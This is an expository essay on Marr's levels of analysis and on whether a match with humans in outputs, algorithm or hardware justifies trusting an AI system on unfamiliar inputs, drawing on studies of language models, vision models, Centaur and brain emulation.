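# Marr's levels and which kind of match with humans would justify trusting a system on unfamiliar inputs

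## Marr's three levels and the question of unfamiliar inputs

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of describing anything that processes information, such as a brain, a shop till or a computer program. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes how it does so, in terms of the representations it uses and the steps that transform them. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. David Marr (1982), a computational neuroscientist, set out the scheme in the first chapter of his book *Vision*. Cognitive scientists adopted it to sort explanations of the mind, and some researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks.

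The scheme also clarifies the loose claim that an AI system is "like a person". The system might be like people in the problem it solves, in how it solves it, or in what it is made of. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the system, because it will eventually meet an input unlike anything in its training and testing. Likeness to people seems to be a reason to expect it to keep behaving as a person would, but it isn't obvious which kind of likeness justifies that expectation. One candidate answer is that only a match of algorithm would, on the grounds that matching outputs show only how the system has behaved so far, and that the same parts can do quite different jobs. Whether this is right depends largely on what "match" and "unlike" mean.

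### The cash register

Marr's own example is a supermarket cash register. It adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase should leave its price unchanged. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not affect the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should bring the spending on it back to zero. These rules belong to the computational level because they hold regardless of how the numbers are written or the sum is done.

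The register needs a way to write numbers. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others harder. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. The register also needs an algorithm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes roughly as an explicit, step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. With Arabic numerals, the usual algorithm is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when their sum exceeds nine. Counting up one unit at a time would give the same totals far more slowly. Marr points out that several algorithms are usually possible even with a fixed notation, and one may be faster than another or better at tolerating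 slight errors in its data.

Marr's third level is the physical machine that carries out the algorithm. A child who adds in columns with a pencil may be following the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of the cash register. Marr also gives the example of a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to run the standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

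Many algorithms can compute the same function, and many machines can run the same algorithm. Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". They are coupled because hardware favours certain algorithms. A brain's connections grow individually and in three dimensions, and they outnumber its nerve cells by a factor of about ten thousand. The conventional computers of Marr's day had only about as many connections as logic gates, so they were better suited to doing many operations one after another. But knowing the hardware only narrows the choice of algorithm and doesn't settle it.

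### A match over a range of inputs

A system matches humans at a given level if it and people are the same at that level over a stated range of inputs. At the computational level, they solve the same problem and give the same outputs for the same inputs. At the algorithmic level, they also use the same representations and follow the same steps. At the implementational level, they are made of the same kind of parts. The child and the register match at the computational level and perhaps at the algorithmic level, but not at the implementational level. A cashier who counts on her fingers matches the register only at the computational level. People also use different methods from one another, so a claim of algorithmic match should specify which people and which method it refers to.

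It is easy to forget the range of inputs over which two systems match. Suppose a cash register has six digits and rolls over to zero after 9,999.99. It still obeys all of Marr's rules: buying nothing costs nothing, the order and grouping of the items don't affect the total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Marr's claim that these rules define addition is therefore slightly too strong. In a corner shop, this register and a careful cashier could agree on every basket for years. They match at the computational level only for totals below 10,000, but nobody could tell that from the shop's receipts.

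A neural network's training data are like those receipts. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. The training distribution is the population these examples come from, in which some kinds of input are common and others are rare or absent. An input is off-distribution, or "out-of-distribution", when it is unlike the inputs used to train and test the system. An input can be unlike them in some respects and familiar in others. For example, a sum of two twelve-digit numbers is new in length to a system trained and tested only on short numbers, though it contains no new digits.

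### Same outputs, same steps

Cognitive science has a pair of terms for matching outputs and matching steps. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they do so by the same algorithm over the same representations. David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, explains the difference with a computer that answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 to the inputs 1 to 6. One hypothesis is that for any input n the computer works out

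(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

A rival hypothesis replaces the final "+ n" with "+ (2n − n)". The two procedures give the same output for every n, so they are weakly equivalent, and no test of outputs could tell them apart. But a machine running the second goes through a different sequence of states. For strong equivalence, Buller requires each intermediate state S of one procedure to correspond to exactly one state f(S) of the other, and if the first procedure moves from S₁ to S₂, the second must move from f(S₁) to f(S₂).

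Buller adds that any function that one algorithm can compute can be computed by indefinitely many, so the evidence for choosing among them must be indirect evidence about those intermediate states. Psychologists have to infer these states in people from outside, whereas researchers can at least look inside a network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a trained network's internals how it produces its outputs.

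Even a user who cares only about behaviour has reason to care about a system's intermediate states, because the algorithm that produces its outputs on tested inputs also produces its outputs on untested ones. If the system were weakly equivalent to a person over all possible inputs, the algorithm would make no difference to this user. But nobody can test all possible inputs, so testing establishes agreement only over the tested range.

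### How many levels?

Buller's definition of strong equivalence refers to a system that can execute both procedures, which presupposes a common set of basic operations. Zenon Pylyshyn called this set the functional architecture. In *Computation and Cognition* (1980) he separated the mind's fixed capacities from the representations and algorithms it uses on particular occasions. He proposed as a test that a capacity belongs to the architecture only if a person's goals, beliefs and tacit knowledge cannot influence it. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) describe this separation as the common pattern among Marr's successors. Allen Newell, John Anderson and Pylyshyn all kept Marr's distinctions but in effect split his algorithmic level into the algorithm and the architecture that executes it. Marr's own earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976),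 had four levels, including one between algorithm and hardware at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms.

Three levels are enough if we also ask about the architecture whenever two systems seem to share an algorithm. For example, a person who forgets a carried digit during a long sum may be following the same steps as a computer whose register never loses one.

Pillow (2024) raises a more awkward objection in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework for neuroscience*. He grants the levels some value but thinks the clean separation of algorithm from implementation suits digital computers much better than brains. He observes that in deep learning, which arrived after Marr, a network's architecture and learning rule are often fundamental to what it can compute. He also thinks recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves,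 could plausibly belong at any of the three levels. The rival schemes he lists have anywhere from two to seven levels.

For trust on unfamiliar inputs, the blurred line between algorithm and implementation matters far more than the number of levels, because a trained network has no program listing apart from its weights. Saying that a network "carries the one" when it adds is a hypothesis that a description in terms of digits and carries fits what the weights do. That hypothesis has to be tested, and for a given network, no tidy description of that sort may fit.

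### Hope, doubt and the training objective

Large language models have made this question practical. These networks learn mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text written mostly by people. A system trained on so much human writing may also have learned human ways of thinking, and may apply them in new situations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be much harder than producing it. Anyone can choose a passage, compute its cryptographic hash, and write down the hash followed by the passage, but a reader who has seen only the hash must work backwards from it to predict the passage. A predictor also has to work out which mistakes people will make, whereas people just make them. It need not be prone to those mistakes itself, just as an actress can play a blunderer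 convincingly without being one. Because the training task is different from being human, and harder, Yudkowsky would find it surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as people do.

That last step is contested. In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he was arguing against the belief that a model trained on human text can get no smarter than the text. His examples are evidence against that belief, but weaker evidence about how an actual model, with limited capacity and training, gets its answers. One reader objected that human brains also work partly by minimising errors in predicting what the senses will deliver next. Another was cautiously hopeful that models may mostly learn to represent "the same obvious things that the brain learns", at least until they grow far beyond imitation. He regarded this as an empirical question for interpretability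 and neuroscience.

Astral Codex Ten's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that dwelling on next-token prediction is "a confusion of levels", because on any level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next sense-datum. If that is right, the training objective doesn't prove that a model thinks in an alien way, or that it thinks like a person. Following a person's reasoning steps might be the most efficient way to predict that person's regular mistakes, or some other method might be more efficient, and the objective rewards both equally.

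The same discussion shows how soon unfamiliar inputs turn up in ordinary use. A reader explaining an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun noted that once a model starts writing, it has to continue text it partly wrote, and each new token takes it a little further from the human text it trained on. His example was ChatGPT annotating a game of chess. At some point it would write that the queen had been captured when it hadn't, an error not found in chess books, and then continue as if that were true. Someone else replied that the prompt is already off-distribution, since very little of the training text consists of instructions to a chatbot.

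In arguments of this kind, it is easy to confuse the procedure that trains a system with the trained system itself, and the literature on levels does not always separate them. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies Marr's scheme to DQN, a method for training agents to play Atari video games. In that paper, the computational level is the goal of maximising reward, the algorithmic level is Q-learning (the rule by which the agent improves), and the implementation level is the neural network. This is a sensible way to compare training methods, but a match with people at the algorithmic level would then be a match in how they learn, not in how a trained agent uses the picture on the screen to choose a move. In what follows, the levels always apply to the trained system. Its algorithm is the steps it now goes through, and what it computes is the function it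 has ended up with, which may not be the one its designers intended.

### Acting like a person and acting well

Trusting a system to act as a person would is different from trusting it to act well. A shop relies on its cash register because the totals are right, and would not rely on it more if it made a tired cashier's mistakes. Similarity to people is useful mainly when nobody can specify in advance what acting well would be, so human conduct has to serve as the standard, or when other people need to anticipate the system's mistakes.

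Language models provide examples of each without the other. Many appear in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which applies methods from cognitive science to these systems. The laws of probability require that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equal zero. People's estimates systematically break this rule, and so did those of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in a broadly similar pattern. People are also more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and language models have shown the same bias. Someone who expected the models to behave like humans would have correctly predicted these failures.

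In choices between gambles, by contrast, models that reasoned step by step before answering almost always chose the option with the higher expected value, which people do not. A forecast based on human behaviour would have been wrong, though the models did better than people by that standard.

Some behaviour is neither humanlike nor good. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters, but only 17% of the time when there were 29. Ku and colleagues attribute the gap to the number 30 appearing more often in ordinary text. Nobody who counts one item at a time fails in this way, but a test that used only lists of 30 would have made GPT-4 seem to count about as well as a careful person.

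## The same function: what agreement in behaviour predicts

On lists of 30 letters, GPT-4 and a careful person nearly always gave the same answer. The claim that they compute the same function could mean three things. They might give the same output for every possible input, which is unrestricted weak equivalence. They might have given the same outputs on the inputs somebody tested. Or they might be solving the same problem, which is closest to what Marr meant when he said that the computational level covers why a system computes what it does. All three pass for a match at the computational level, but they justify very different expectations about unfamiliar inputs.

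### Total agreement, tested agreement and a shared problem

Agreement on every possible input would guarantee agreement on unfamiliar ones, but nobody can observe it. There are about 8 × 10²³ pairs of twelve-digit numbers, so a machine that checked a billion sums a second would need more than 25 million years to check them all. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that two programs agree on every input without running either, but such a proof requires a complete specification of both, and we have none for a person.

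Researchers measure agreement on the inputs they test, which by itself implies nothing about any other input. Anyone who had tried Buller's computer only on the inputs 1 to 5 would have concluded that it just repeats its input, and their prediction for 6 would have been badly wrong.

Tests do support predictions when future inputs come from the same population as the test inputs. If testers draw n inputs at random and find no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one disagreement more than 95% of the time. For three thousand matching baskets, that limit is about one in a thousand, but it applies only to the shop the baskets came from. Totals above 9,999.99 might turn up once in a million sales at the corner shop but in most sales at a car dealer's, so the six-digit register could pass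 every test at the shop and still be useless to the dealer.

Knowing that two systems solve the same problem can help us predict what they will do on inputs nobody has tried. If we know that the cashier and the register are both totalling the basket, we can predict that they will agree on a combination of goods that is new to both, because it has only one correct total. This works only while both solve the problem well. We can't predict from the problem alone that a tired cashier will drop a carried digit or that the register will roll over to zero. Knowing the problem also helps much less when it has many acceptable answers. Two people writing a letter of condolence share a problem, but nobody would expect them to write the same letter.

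### Embers of autoregression

It can be hard to tell which problem a system is solving, because two different problems may have the same answers on almost every input that anyone tests. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues used this fact to predict where language models would go wrong. Their argument, as Ku and colleagues summarise it, starts from the training objective. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, which is called autoregression, and good predictions depend on how common different sequences are. A model should therefore do better when the right answer is a common piece of text than when it is a rare one, even on tasks like counting, where how common an answer is has no bearing on whether it is right.

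McCoy and colleagues derived the prediction from a Bayesian analysis. As an invented example, suppose a model has processed a list imperfectly, and the information it has extracted favours 29 letters over 30 by three to one. Suppose also that the number 30 is ten times as common as 29 in text of that kind. Bayes' rule combines the two ratios and puts 30 ahead by ten to three, so the best prediction is 30, although the list has 29 letters. If the model had counted reliably, so that the evidence favoured 29 by a million to one, it would hardly matter that 30 is more common. So a good enough predictor gives the same answers as a counter, except when the evidence is weak and the right answer is rare.

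GPT-4's far better score on lists of 30 letters than on lists of 29 fits this prediction. So do its scores at decoding a simple cipher, which were 51% when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. A person who decoded letter by letter would have no reason to do worse on the unlikely strings, though one who guessed at half-decoded words might. McCoy and colleagues called such traces of the training objective "embers of autoregression".

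GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores are not evidence of how well current models count or decode. A later model trained on the same objective might count so reliably that the objective's influence no longer shows. Ku and colleagues also warn that a poor score may reflect the wording of a question rather than a lack of ability.

The embers do count in favour of the computational level, because McCoy and colleagues predicted them from the training objective without looking inside any model. This somewhat weakens the claim that only an algorithmic match would let us predict behaviour on new inputs. But the prediction covered the direction of the errors and not their size, and it was that models would depart from careful human counting. Unfamiliar inputs often have unusual right answers, so a system that leans towards common text may be least like a careful person on the inputs where we hoped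 to rely on the likeness.

### Do vision models make human mistakes?

Two students who each score 90% in an exam may have missed completely different questions, so a comparison between people and machines should look at which mistakes they make as well as how many. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 31 vision models as images became harder to recognise. It used an existing benchmark in which people and models sort pictures into 16 categories. The benchmark distorts the pictures at several strengths, for example by blurring them, adding noise or lowering the contrast.

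It isn't obvious what would make a picture off-distribution for a person, since nobody has a record of everything a person has seen. Xu and colleagues therefore measured unfamiliarity by how far a distortion lowered human accuracy. They converted each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), and gave each distortion the score

Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / (standard deviation of logits on undistorted images).

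The scores fell into four clusters, which Xu and colleagues labelled reference, near, far and extreme. They excluded the extreme cluster from the comparison with models because people did no better than chance on it, so there was no human recognition to match.

They compared mistakes in two ways. Error consistency is based on how often two observers are both right or both wrong about the same image. If their accuracies are p_A and p_B and their errors are unrelated, they should agree in this sense at a rate of

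p_exp = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B).

Error consistency is (p_obs − p_exp)/(1 − p_exp), where p_obs is the rate at which two observers agree and p_exp is the rate expected by chance. If each observer is right 90% of the time, p_exp is 0.82. If they agree on 91% of the images, their error consistency is 0.5. The other measure, misclassification agreement, covers only the images that both observers got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong label, again allowing for chance.

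Which models made the most humanlike mistakes depended on how distorted the images were. Convolutional networks detect local patterns and combine them into larger ones. Under mild distortion, their mistakes were more humanlike than those of vision transformers, even though the transformers were usually more accurate on clear images. Under severe distortion, the transformers' mistakes were more humanlike. The convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blurred and noisy images, while the transformers matched vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The vision-language models ranked high under both mild and severe distortion.

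One possible explanation, according to Xu and colleagues, is that texture and shape usually go together. A network that recognises cats by their fur will agree with a person who recognises them by their outline until a distortion removes one cue and leaves the other. Another is that people also use texture to some extent when the distortion is mild.

People don't always make the same mistakes, so Xu and colleagues divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. They conclude that no model approaches the human level overall, although under mild distortion several came near it in their choice of wrong labels. People also agreed with one another less as the distortions became more severe, so human-like behaviour becomes a looser standard as inputs get stranger.

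Only four people in the study saw each condition, and the models were standard research networks such as ResNet and CLIP, far from today's largest multimodal systems. The model families differed in both training and design, and Xu and colleagues cannot say which caused the difference in results. Their scale also measures how hard images are for people rather than how far they are from a model's training data, and a badly blurred photograph might be fairly similar to images that a web-trained model has seen. Even so, anyone who chose between convolutional networks and transformers by how humanlike they were on mildly distorted images would have picked the family that was less humanlike on severely distorted ones.

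### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

A natural response is to collect much more human data and choose whichever model fits it best. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, checked whether this procedure finds the right model by trying it in a setting where they knew the answer. They started from a collection of 4.7 million human judgments about photographs of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a person saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. (Other researchers use judgments of similarity to train networks to be more humanlike.)

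A vision network can do this task if we treat its internal activations as a measure of how similar two pictures are. The odd one out is the picture that doesn't belong to the most similar pair. For pictures a, b and c, the probability that the network picks a is

e^(S_bc/T) / (e^(S_ab/T) + e^(S_ac/T) + e^(S_bc/T)),

where S_bc is the similarity of b and c, and T sets how random the choices are. Researchers often improve a network's fit by first learning a linear transformation that reweights and mixes its features. The transformation makes the comparison flexible, since each network can change its measure of similarity to suit the human data.

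Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to the human judgments in this way, adjusting T so that each network's choices varied about as much as people's do. People vary a good deal, and the majority choice of other participants predicts a given person's choice only 67.8% of the time. Avitan and Golan then used a technique called model recovery. They generated artificial choices from one of the fitted networks, fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch, including the one that had generated them, and checked which best predicted choices not used in the fitting. Recovery succeeds when the network that generated the choices predicts best. They repeated this 600 times for each size of dataset, using every network in turn as the source.

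The comparison often failed to identify the network that had produced the choices. With a few thousand trials, the true source fit best less than 20% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. The figure was below 50% with 100,000 trials and below 80% with 4.2 million. One version of OpenAI's CLIP repeatedly came out as the best model of choices that other networks had made. Avitan and Golan also ran an easier test with a larger set of 30 networks, in which they tried to identify only the source's type of training. The best-fitting network indicated the correct type 73.7% of the time.

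The flexibility of the transformation was a large part of the problem. When Avitan and Golan restricted it, recovery improved, but the networks predicted real people less well. With the most flexible fit, several networks predicted the human judgments almost as well as people's own variability allows, and no single network was significantly ahead of the rest. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. The problem is probably worse with real people than in the simulations, where the true source was always among the candidates, because none of the 20 networks is a human mind. The exact percentages would change with a different set of networks or task.

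Someone who wants predictions for more photographs of the same kind may not care which of the tied networks is right, because any of them will do. The choice matters if the networks behave differently on unfamiliar images, and the data on which they tied give no basis for choosing between them there. Avitan and Golan therefore suggest testing on off-distribution images, or on images chosen to make the networks disagree.

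### Inattentional blindness in people and machines

In one experiment, people counting basketball passes often failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and it affects experts too. In a later study, 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a small gorilla that researchers had inserted into a chest scan. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, claims that AI models show the same behaviour but probably by a different mechanism.

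Shin wrote 64 radiology cases that each described a lung nodule and an unrelated but dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung. Four models almost always mentioned the dangerous finding when told to report everything significant. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None mentioned it when told to report only the nodule.

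A visual version came closer to the gorilla experiment. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. The two OpenAI models never mentioned the star while counting, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When Shin asked the models to describe everything visible, they reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases.

Larger models differed sharply. On 24 of the written cases, GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding in every valid answer to the narrower instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases. The omission was therefore not common to all seven models that Shin tested.

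Shin argues that the mechanism is different because people have a limited capacity for attention, whereas a model of this type has no such bottleneck and narrows its report to fit the instruction. As evidence, Shin notes that the models report the finding when asked an open question. But people also see the gorilla when they have nothing to count, so this evidence fits both mechanisms.

A more informative experiment by Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule from none to three. A single question suppressed almost all mention of the dangerous finding, but further questions led some models to mention it more often, the opposite of what we'd expect if limited capacity caused the omissions. Claude Haiku 4.5 never mentioned the finding with one question but mentioned it 88% of the time with three. Average answers grew from 189 characters to 1,046 over the same range, which suggests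 that some omissions happened because short answers had room only for the nodule. But the OpenAI models still left the finding out of their longer answers, so length can't be the whole explanation.

All this is inference from behaviour, as Shin did not examine the models' internals. The two language models that scored the answers were also among the models tested. A simpler reading is that a model told to report only the nodule is following its instructions. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because of their instructions. That is true, but the radiologists who missed it were not leaving it out to comply with a request. Whatever explains the models' omissions, a hospital that expected them to follow the human pattern would have expected a busier task to make them worse, and would have been wrong about Claude Haiku 4.5.

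### Centaur

General-purpose language models can be poor at predicting people's choices. Ku and colleagues report that when researchers asked models to predict how people would choose between gambles, the models predicted far more rational choices than people made. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to fix this by training a language model, which they called Centaur, directly on human choices.

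Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. Binz and colleagues transcribed 160 psychological experiments into text, ranging from gambling tasks to memory tests, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. They left Llama's weights fixed and trained a small set of extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to predict what each participant did next. Only the participants' responses counted towards the training signal, so training did not reward predicting the wording of the experiments.

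Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had held out from each experiment, and on experiments that were not in the training data. One of these retold a familiar task about spaceships and treasure with magic carpets. In another, participants chose repeatedly among three slot machines, whereas the training data had versions with two machines or with more than three. A third used logical reasoning problems based on a law school admission test, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of training. They measured negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people chose.

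| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure (three slot machines) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means that a model gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64% on average (a geometric average), and 0.56 means about 57%. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in how many responses they allow. Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than the specialised models did in all but one experiment. It also predicted behaviour robustly in six further experiments outside the training data, on subjects such as moral decisions and economic games.

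In these comparisons, Centaur was given a participant's earlier choices and predicted the next one. Simulation is harder because the model has to continue from its own choices, so small errors can build up. In a simulated two-machine gambling task, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, against 52.78 for people, and had a similar tendency to explore the option it had less information about. In another test, it predicted the strategies of human players with 64% accuracy but those of artificial players with only 35%, and people are also worse at predicting artificial players.

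This is substantial evidence that Centaur agrees with people beyond its training data, and Binz and colleagues obtained it without showing that Centaur uses the algorithms people use. However, the changes were mostly moderate. The magic carpets were a new story for a task already in the training data, and three slot machines fall between the numbers used there. Logical reasoning was a bigger change, but on that task Centaur was compared only with Llama.

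Another result in the same paper illustrates how little we can infer about mechanism from a good fit. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. They used Centaur to find choices that a simpler model failed to predict, then improved the simpler model. The improved model was a weighted average of two rules of thumb, one that counts positive ratings and one that favours the more reliable expert. It fit the choices about as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion weights, scoring 71.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a standard measure where lower is better.

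Several groups have objected to the larger claims for Centaur. Researchers at Zhejiang University, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), altered the text it received in four of the tasks it predicted best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the participants' choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading order, and on two tasks with only the choices. The researchers conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses, and does not truly understand the instructions. However, it did best with the original text, so it made some use of the context.

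The test with the misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because Centaur's task was to predict what a participant did, and the record showed that the participant kept pressing other keys. A sensible human forecaster would also have ignored the instruction. The test with only the choices is stronger evidence, because it shows that on some tasks Centaur can outperform the specialised models with no information about what the participant was deciding. Repetition may be a real human habit that the specialised models miss. But a system that relies on such habits has no obvious way to predict what people will do when a new situation gives them a reason to act differently.

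Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Binz and colleagues never put Centaur through severe tests, meaning tests of the particular effects that distinguish psychological theories. They also object that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and report that it behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple experimental manipulations or absurd instructions. The objection about limits matters most for unfamiliar inputs. A person's memory limits apply in every experiment, including new ones, but a model that has only learned to imitate their effects in past experiments may not show them in a new one.

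Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that the method used to train Centaur could fit data in which memories become more available as time passes as easily as it fits real data. No serious theory of human memory allows that pattern, so we learn little from the method's success about what makes human behaviour human. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it is less damaging to the trained model, which, like people, predicted artificial players poorly.

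Centaur's agreement with people might also not depend on its special training. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the spaceship task without training them on it. These models predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues use this result to support a general argument that many internal organisations can produce the same outputs, so it is a fallacy to explain a machine's humanlike output with the theory that explains the human output.

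Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to these critics. In their paper, though, they concede part of the argument: they describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step, and propose studying its internals to see how it processes information. Orr and colleagues note that an earlier version of the paper described Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version is more cautious.

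Centaur has coped with new stories, new numbers of options and a new domain. For anyone who wants predictions and has no interest in theory, this record is a reason to expect it to cope with further changes of about the same size, whatever its algorithm. I think critics who care mainly about explanation tend to undervalue that. But the record is no guide to kinds of change that nobody has tried on both Centaur and people. Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur's makers never gave human participants the text versions of the experiments that Centaur reads. Until someone does, and includes the absurd instructions, we won't know how people would respond to the inputs on which Centaur looks least human.

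## The same hardware or the same representations

We could expect an exact copy of a person's brain to respond as the person would, even to an input that neither had met before, whereas with Centaur we have to guess what it will do in new situations. If the copy matched the original atom for atom, was in the same state and received the same inputs, it would run the same algorithm and so compute the same function. We could expect this without knowing what the algorithm was or how the brain worked.

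### A complete copy

The claim that only a match of algorithm would justify trust is therefore false as it stands, because a complete match of implementation would also justify it. A defender could reply that we trust the copy only because it shares the brain's algorithm. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a survey of methods for studying brains and artificial networks, describes the implementation level as the neural substrate of the algorithm. On that description, copying the whole substrate also copies the algorithm. The defender's reply is fair, but it weakens the claim, which now allows any match that guarantees the same algorithm, even if the people who achieve it don't know what the algorithm is.

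The copy has to be complete, though, because two registers from the same production line will charge different amounts if one has last year's prices. Any two healthy adults have brains with the same kinds of cells arranged on the same general plan, yet one may speak only French and the other only Japanese. Even a perfect copy of a person's brain would gradually diverge from the original, because random molecular events affect when neurons fire. We could still expect the copy to do something the person might well have done, and we can't expect more than that of the person either.

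Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail that an emulation might need, from a model of the brain's large functional modules down to quantum mechanics. In an informal poll at a workshop, most of the experts favoured something between the fourth level, a network of spiking neurons, and the sixth, which includes chemical concentrations inside the cells. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second at the fourth level and 10²⁵ at the sixth, or ten million times as many.

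An emulation of this kind reproduces the steps that neurons go through, but it runs on chips, so it isn't strictly a match of parts. Its makers choose the level of detail and have to assume that behaviour doesn't depend on anything below it, which is partly an assumption about how the brain computes. Wiring alone is too little detail. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Nobody can work out the worm's behaviour from the diagram alone, because it shows which cells connect but not how strongly each connection acts.

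A copy of a human brain would also contain far more than most predictions need. To predict how a woman would read a half-hidden road sign, we don't need her childhood memories or the control of her breathing, but a copy of her brain would include both. Similarly, we can predict a cash register's totals, including when they roll over to zero, from the rule for addition and the number of digits, without a map of its transistors.

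### Predicting neurons from a network

Existing AI systems match the brain much more loosely. Vision researchers put a number on the resemblance by testing how well a network's internal activity predicts recordings from neurons, often in monkeys. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, describe the procedure behind Brain-Score, an online ranking of models. Experimenters show a monkey a set of images and record from its inferotemporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. They give the network the same images and, for each image x, reduce the activity of one layer to a list of numbers a₁(x), …, aₖ(x). For each neuron, they then look for the weights that bring

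w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₖaₖ(x) + b

as close as possible to the neuron's response. After doing this for every layer, they take the layer that fits best and use it to predict recordings that played no part in the fitting.

A high score shows that the layer carries much of the same information as the neurons. The network may have obtained that information differently, and it may use it differently. Suppose one cash register adds in columns and another counts up one unit at a time. If we scored them in the same way but recorded only from the wires that hold the finished total, each register would predict the other perfectly, even though they run different algorithms.

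The fitted weights add to the problem because they can pick out whatever features happen to correlate with a neuron's response in the recorded images, such as texture instead of shape. A similar fit made it hard for Avitan and Golan to tell which network had produced a set of choices.

### Accuracy and likeness to the brain

There is a serious case for taking these scores as evidence of a shared mechanism. Soon after deep networks' first major success in vision, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as inferotemporal neurons do. Linsley and colleagues recount that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. Yamins's group concluded that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the brain. If so, networks trained on the same problem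 might arrive at similar solutions without anyone copying the brain. Rosa Cao and Yamins later argued that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so the resemblance should grow as the tasks become more demanding.

For some years, as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they also became better at predicting the responses of inferotemporal neurons. Linsley and colleagues report that this stopped at an accuracy of about 70%, when the best networks explained roughly half the variance in those responses. Networks have since become more accurate but worse at predicting the neurons' responses.

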